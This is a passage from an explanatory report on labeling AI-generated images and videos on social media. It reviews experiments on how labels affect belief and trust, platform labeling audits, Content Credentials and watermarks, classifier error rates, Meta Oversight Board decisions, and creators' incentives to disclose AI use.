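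| AI image, true claim | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Lower |
| Human-made image, false claim | A previously unknown species has appeared in Chernobyl | Higher |
| Human-made image, true claim | Someone tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No detectable change |

The researchers considered three possibilities. Labels might remind people to think about truth in general, which would improve their judgments of every post. Labels might do this only for the posts that carry them. Or people might treat a label as a sign of falsehood and its absence as a sign of truth. The results fit the last possibility best, although belief in true claims with human-made images should then have risen too, and it did not. People also followed the labels on AI images in the group where some labels were wrong.

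The benefit was modest. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But discernment, measured as *d′*, fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. This measure is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as a person accepts more true claims relative to false ones. For a person with no bias toward answering "true" or "false", the drop is equivalent to going from about 59% to 58% correct answers.

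That fall is less certain than the pattern in the table. It only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046), and the researchers had expected the gains and losses from relying on labels to balance out. The size of any change in discernment also depends on the mix of posts. The experiment used equal numbers of all four combinations, but the researchers couldn't find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they created them by rewriting captions. In a feed with few such posts, labels would cast doubt on true claims less often, but they could mislead people more often if the feed were full of old photographs with false captions.

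The instructions may have exaggerated the effect as well. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to identify posts with false claims, and told the groups with labels that the platform tried to label AI images. Someone looking for falsehoods could easily take the label as a hint. People scrolling a feed for fun might pay it less attention.

Overestimating how many AI images were labeled can't fully explain why people believed more false claims with human-made images. In the group where every AI image had a label, 67.3% said they had the impression that some labels were missing. The question may have planted the idea, but these people don't seem to have trusted the system blindly. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that labels may draw attention toward AI and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. If so, labeling every AI image wouldn't solve the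 problem.

### Do labels erode trust in general?

Experiments with labels so far give little support to the broader worry that constant reminders of AI will make people doubt everything, including true news. In their first experiment, Altay and Gilardi detected no effect of labels on trust in the news, journalists or news on social media. In their second, they detected no effect on trust in the news.

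Wang and colleagues expected the ChatGPT notice on their article to make people more concerned about misinformation online. Concern barely changed (−0.014 points on a five-point scale), and the margin of error allows for a rise of at most about 0.07, less than half the size of the notice's effect on the article's perceived accuracy. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which warnings about misinformation increased distrust of unrelated information. The loss of trust that Toff and Simon found was in the outlet that had published the AI-written article.

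A person who becomes generally cynical should call more claims false, including true ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this tendency separately from discernment and found no difference between people who saw labels and people who didn't. Participants in all the groups leaned toward disbelief, so labels can't have been the main cause.

People who worry about general distrust often cite the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw invented responses from the politicians. False claims that the story was misinformation won the politicians more support than silence or an apology did. The tactic worked against written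 reports but was largely ineffective against video, and it didn't reduce general trust in the media.

Video may not remain such strong protection, since Clark and Lewandowsky's general reminder about deepfakes made even the genuine confession less persuasive. Altay and Gilardi also cite earlier research in which telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think real videos were fake.

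These findings concern awareness of fakes, and AI labels may not have the same effect. A label might be another reminder that fakes exist, but reliable labels could also make it harder to dismiss real footage as fake. If viewers knew that a platform labeled nearly all AI videos, a mayor caught taking a bribe on camera would struggle to explain why the recording had no label. If the platform missed many AI videos, the mayor could say it had missed this one. If it mistakenly labeled the real recording "AI-generated", the mayor could cite the label as evidence. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno did not vary AI labels, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

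### Label fatigue

All the label experiments described here measured reactions within a single sitting. Wang and colleagues showed people one labeled article. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study typically finished in ten minutes, and the researchers call for research on repeated exposure. There is therefore very little direct evidence on label fatigue, a supposed decline in attention to labels as people see more of them. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, labels had a similar effect whether four or eight of the 16 headlines carried them, but this is almost no evidence of how people respond to seeing thousands of labels over a year.

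Any decline could occur because people stop noticing labels, or because they notice them but no longer mind as AI becomes an ordinary tool. Wang and colleagues found that a short explanation of generative AI shrank the accuracy penalty, which makes the second possibility plausible. Pawelczyk and colleagues have run two follow-up eye-tracking studies to learn whether users overlook labels or see them without taking in what they mean.

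This distinction affects how much people trust content that seems to have no label. If people no longer mind AI, they have less reason to find a missing label reassuring. But if they stop noticing labels and still assume that the platform labels AI content, they may mistake a labeled fake for an unlabeled picture and trust it more than they would on a platform without labels.

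## Can labels be made complete and accurate enough?

Platforms label more AI-made content than they did a year ago, but they still miss many of the posts where a label would matter most. They also sometimes label human-made pictures as AI-made. How often each error occurs depends largely on how a picture gets its label.

### From the generator to the feed

Suppose the newspaper makes its flood picture with an image generator, crops it in an editing program and posts it on Instagram. The simplest way to get the picture labeled is for the newspaper to disclose the use of AI when it uploads the file. Disclosure works for content from any tool, but it depends on the uploader's honesty.

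The platform may also find Content Credentials in the file. These are signed metadata that follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When the generator saves the image, it records which tool made the image. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the image data that changes if the image changes, and signs the record with the company's private key. Cropping changes the hash, so the editing program has to add its own signed record.

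To check the credentials, a platform recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted companies. If everything matches, the check shows whose software signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture since. The platform can then see whether the record lists an AI tool and decide whether to show a label. Some generators use simpler metadata instead. Meta AI, for example, writes a standard "digital source type" into the file, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

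Metadata sits beside the image in the file, so it disappears if a program saves the image without it. With an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, the generator slightly alters the image's own pixels in a pattern that a matching detector can recognize. Security researchers generally conclude that watermarks can survive ordinary handling but not a determined effort to remove them.

A classifier is a model that estimates how likely it is that AI made a picture, based on the picture alone. It doesn't need a mark, so it can catch content from tools that don't add one, but it can also flag authentic photographs.

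### How much content gets a label

*Drowning in AI Slop* tested how well platforms detect AI content when the uploader doesn't disclose it. On 21 September 2026, researchers used ten popular generators to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the videos also on YouTube, then checked for labels a day later. The platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

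Missing machine-readable marks explain little of the shortfall in labeling. Free tools could find a mark in 15 of the 17 files, but platforms labeled only 34 of the 52 uploads of those files. TikTok, for instance, labeled neither OpenAI file, even though both carried Content Credentials.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a similar test in March with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table compares the results.

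| Platform | Labeled in March 2026 | Labeled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | – | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | – |

In an earlier test, in October 2025, Indicator found labels on only 169 of 516 posts, and TikTok labeled nothing except videos from its own tool. The trend is encouraging, and Instagram's jump is too large to be chance. But the two tests used different generators, and Indicator found that even the uploading device could affect the result. YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models in March, according to IPTC, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video it received.

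When the researchers in the September test downloaded their posts, they also found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks. The exceptions were marks that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to the files it had labeled. So if someone downloads a labeled video from one platform and reposts it on another, the second platform may have much less evidence that the video is AI-generated.

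These uploads were easy cases, since nobody had tried to hide anything. The same researchers also collected 10,722 real posts in August 2026, mostly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 from searches on risky topics, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Deepfakes from searches for terms such as "madewithai" had labels more often. People who advertise their use of AI are probably more willing to disclose it and less likely to remove marks.

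With only 43 deepfakes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%, even if the sample were random. It wasn't, because the researchers chose the search terms and the platforms' recommendation systems influenced the results. The researchers also counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes, and they couldn't see posts the platforms had already deleted. Still, the deepfakes they found were widely viewed, with a median of 160,000 views among those with a public count.

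Some labels are also hard to see. Only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, while the rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away. A newspaper that relied on a label hidden this way would not comply with Article 50.

### Labels on pictures that people made

The audit provides less evidence about mislabeling. Five posts carried a platform's AI label although the researchers had found no clear sign of AI in them. The researchers suspect these were fakes too good for them to spot, but some could have been authentic posts labeled by mistake.

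The best-known case of mislabeling came from accurate metadata. In April 2024, Meta announced that it would label pictures "Made with AI" when it detected industry-standard signals of AI use. Photographers and other users soon complained that the label appeared on their photographs after trivial edits. Leibowicz recounts in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (2024) that using an AI tool just to extend a background could trigger the label. The metadata correctly recorded the use of an AI tool, but "Made with AI" suggested that AI had made the whole picture.

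Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that summer and indicated that the amount of AI editing would matter more in future. The new label offended fewer photographers but gave viewers less information, and TechSpot reports complaints that it was vague or easy to miss. Leibowicz doubts that the amount of editing is the right test. In a fake video of a president, a single AI-generated swear word can mislead more than an entirely synthetic background. She suggests looking to systems such as X's Community Notes, in which users write context for a post and X shows it if raters with different political views find it helpful.

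Classifiers make another kind of mistake, and their errors add up even when they are rare. Imagine a million posts, of which 10% are AI-made, and a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly labels 90,000 of the 100,000 AI-made posts and mislabels 9,000 of the 900,000 others. So 9,000 of its 99,000 labels, or about 9%, are wrong. In general, if *b* is the share of posts that are AI-made, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, the share of labels that are wrong is:

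(1 − *b*)*f* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If only 1% of posts were AI-made, the same classifier would produce 9,900 wrong labels and 9,000 correct ones. A platform could demand stronger evidence before labeling a post, but it would then miss more AI content.

The problem gets worse if a platform uses the classifier only on posts without a mark, though that is otherwise a sensible approach. Suppose that marks identify 60,000 of the 100,000 AI-made posts in the first example. The classifier then catches 36,000 of the remaining 40,000 but still mislabels 9,000 authentic posts, so a fifth of the labels it adds are wrong. Labels would cover 96% of AI-made posts, which is excellent, but the people behind the 9,000 mislabeled posts would have to explain that their photographs are real.

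YouTube partly remedies mislabeling by letting creators remove labels added by the internal detection system it introduced in May 2026. They cannot remove labels based on more reliable signals. A creator whose real video was labeled as AI-generated can fix the error, but someone trying to deceive viewers can also remove a correct label.

### Meta and its Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, has pressed the company to label more content. The Board can overturn Meta's decision on a post, but Meta can decline its broader recommendations. In its February 2024 ruling on an edited video of President Biden, the Board argued that labels might be easier to apply at scale than fact-checks, which vary in quality between languages and markets.

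The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) explains that Meta now has three labels for AI-generated or altered content. "AI info" depends on how the content was made. "High Risk" is for altered or synthetic content that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter, and "High Risk AI" is for such content when there are reliable signs that AI was involved. Software can add "AI info", but only Meta's in-house policy teams can add the other two.

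That decision, from March 2026, shows how a prominent fake can get past all three. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of destruction in Haifa. At the time, Meta could automatically label only still images, so a label on the video depended on the page disclosing that it was AI-generated. Six users reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it, and it received more than 700,000 views. Meta's policy team looked at it only after the Board took up the case, and decided it was too late for a label to be relevant. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label.

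A real case like the flood picture occurred in the same war. Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The prison really had been attacked, but forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated.

The Board recommended that Meta use its "High Risk" labels far more often, show Content Credentials wherever they are available, and write a separate set of rules for AI content. Meta replied on 8 May. Mansour, who is a co-chair of the Board and so not a neutral judge of the reply, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta declined to write separate rules, reported progress on credentials, watermarks and detection, and said it was still assessing whether it could use the "High Risk" labels more often. Instagram has made at least some progress since then. In the September test, it automatically labeled videos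 from Google, OpenAI and Grok.

The Oversight Board's latest decisions, of 17 September 2026, are harsher. One of them, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, ordered Meta to remove as hate speech a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appears to excuse rape by refugees. The majority added that if the video had not broken that rule, Meta should have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority thought an "AI info" label would have been enough, and another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

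Meta had argued that the video needed no label because it was satire, had reached few people and did not come shortly before an election. Metadata cannot settle these judgments about context. Ten months after the video appeared, the Board could not agree on the right label, so it is hard to see how Meta could make such decisions quickly and in large numbers. Labels about AI use are much easier to automate, which helps explain why platforms rely on them.

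The Oversight Board made nine recommendations across this case and another it decided the same day, according to Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026). *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they include showing "high risk" content to fewer people and putting a warning screen in front of AI-generated content.

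### Do creators have a reason to disclose?

YouTube requires creators to disclose when they use AI to generate photorealistic content or meaningfully alter it. TikTok requires disclosure for AI-generated or significantly edited content that shows realistic-looking scenes or people, and creators can use a clear caption, watermark or sticker instead of TikTok's own label. An obvious cartoon of a flood needs no disclosure under either rule. Instagram requires disclosure for realistic video and audio but not for images, and X has no explicit requirement, according to *Drowning in AI Slop*.

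Creators themselves applied about 40% of the AI labels that the auditors found on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where this was measurable. But only one of the 43 deepfakes on risky topics had a caption that mentioned AI.

Lost engagement gives even honest creators a reason to keep quiet. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) showed almost 700 people social media posts labeled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated, in two online experiments. The content was identical, so only the label could explain any difference. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, gives the drops in emotional engagement compared with posts labeled as human-created:

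| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | 24 points | 46 points |
| Factual, such as a product description | 13 points | 27 points |

Participants also said they were less willing to like and share the AI-labeled posts. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, examined engagement with posts that disclose AI use. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites both studies as evidence that labels can reduce engagement.

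These drops are far larger than those Wittenberg and colleagues found. In their study, the label "AI-Generated" barely changed people's willingness to share misleading news images. One reason may be that people follow an influencer partly for the person, whereas they may share a striking news picture whoever made it. Another may be that the AI-labeled posts were compared with posts labeled "human-created", which may have attracted extra goodwill. If so, the figures overstate what a creator loses by adding an AI label to an otherwise unlabeled post.

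Whether a purely self-interested creator discloses depends on the loss, the risk of detection and the penalty. Say a label costs the creator *L* in lost engagement, and the platform detects undisclosed AI content with probability *q*, adds the label itself and imposes a penalty worth *P*. Disclosing costs *L*, and staying silent costs *q*(*L* + *P*) on average. Disclosure therefore pays only if:

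*P* > *L*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If the platform detects a third of undisclosed content, the penalty has to be more than twice the loss from the label to encourage disclosure. If it detects 61%, a penalty of about two-thirds of the loss is enough, so better detection also encourages disclosure. However, Meta does not always impose a penalty. The company confirmed to the Oversight Board that it had imposed no penalty for failing to disclose the use of AI on the user who posted the councillor video, as Bot Mutiny reports.

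Platforms increase *L* when they show AI content to fewer people. Since August 2026, Snapchat has not recommended wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, and LinkedIn uses classifiers to identify low-quality AI posts and recommends them less, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. Platforms have good reasons to limit spam, but if disclosure itself triggers the demotion, people who are honest about their tools lose reach. The Board's proposal to demote only "high risk" content would avoid most of this problem, since an innocuous post with an "AI info" label would keep its reach.

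Wessel argues that many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook to protect engagement. According to Meta figures he cites, only about 0.006% of users interacted with its AI labels. YouTube, by contrast, announced in May 2026 that it would make labels more prominent, placing them directly below the player on ordinary videos and on top of the picture in Shorts.

### Certifying authentic pictures instead

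Because of these difficulties, some people propose certifying authentic pictures instead. A camera can sign a photograph with Content Credentials at the moment of capture, and each program that later edits it can add a signed record of the changes. The main attraction is that photojournalists want to keep a photo's credentials, unlike deceivers, who want to remove AI marks. This approach also doesn't require anyone to detect the output of every AI generator.

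A credential can also help with old photographs presented as new, which AI labels miss completely. If a camera signs the date of a flood photograph, a platform that displays the date will expose anyone who reposts the picture years later as last night's flood. Credentials could also reduce the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss real content as fake. The Oversight Board noted that during the crises in Iran and Venezuela in 2026, people dismissed authentic content as fabricated and passed off AI-generated content as authentic. A valid credential would make authentic content harder to dismiss, although it proves only that a camera recorded the scene, which could still have been staged.

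Critics reply that credentials do little if few people have them and platforms don't show them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read credentials but sometimes use them only internally. He expected more platforms to display the information soon. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator in March that the platforms have the talent to implement the standard "tomorrow" and lack only the will.

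The human rights group WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, warned in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) that systems for proving authenticity could expose people to surveillance and exclude those without the right technology. A signed record of when and where someone filmed a police beating is useful evidence, but it could also help the police find the person who filmed it. Defenders of Content Credentials point out that the standard does not require a creator's name and that a device can leave out the location. Leaving out these details protects people only if it is the default and no government or platform demands them.

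The worry about people without credentials becomes more serious as adoption grows. Suppose that 20% of pictures are fake, that no fake has a credential, and that 5% of authentic pictures do. A picture without a credential then has a 21% chance of being fake, barely higher than the chance for any picture. If 90% of authentic pictures have one, the chance rises to 71%. A villager who films a massacre on an old phone would therefore face far more suspicion if credentials were common than if they were rare.

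Viewers could avoid some of this by considering who is likely to have a credential. If hardly anyone in the village owns a phone that signs its pictures, a missing credential is little evidence that the villager's video is fake, however common credentials are elsewhere. But someone scrolling through a feed rarely knows what phones people use in a distant village, so a platform would have to supply that context or tell viewers that a missing credential is not evidence of fakery.

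WITNESS supported the Oversight Board's March decision and highlights its recommendations to use Content Credentials at scale and build stronger detection tools. A platform can display credentials where they exist without treating people who lack them as suspects, and detection tools can help verify those people's footage.
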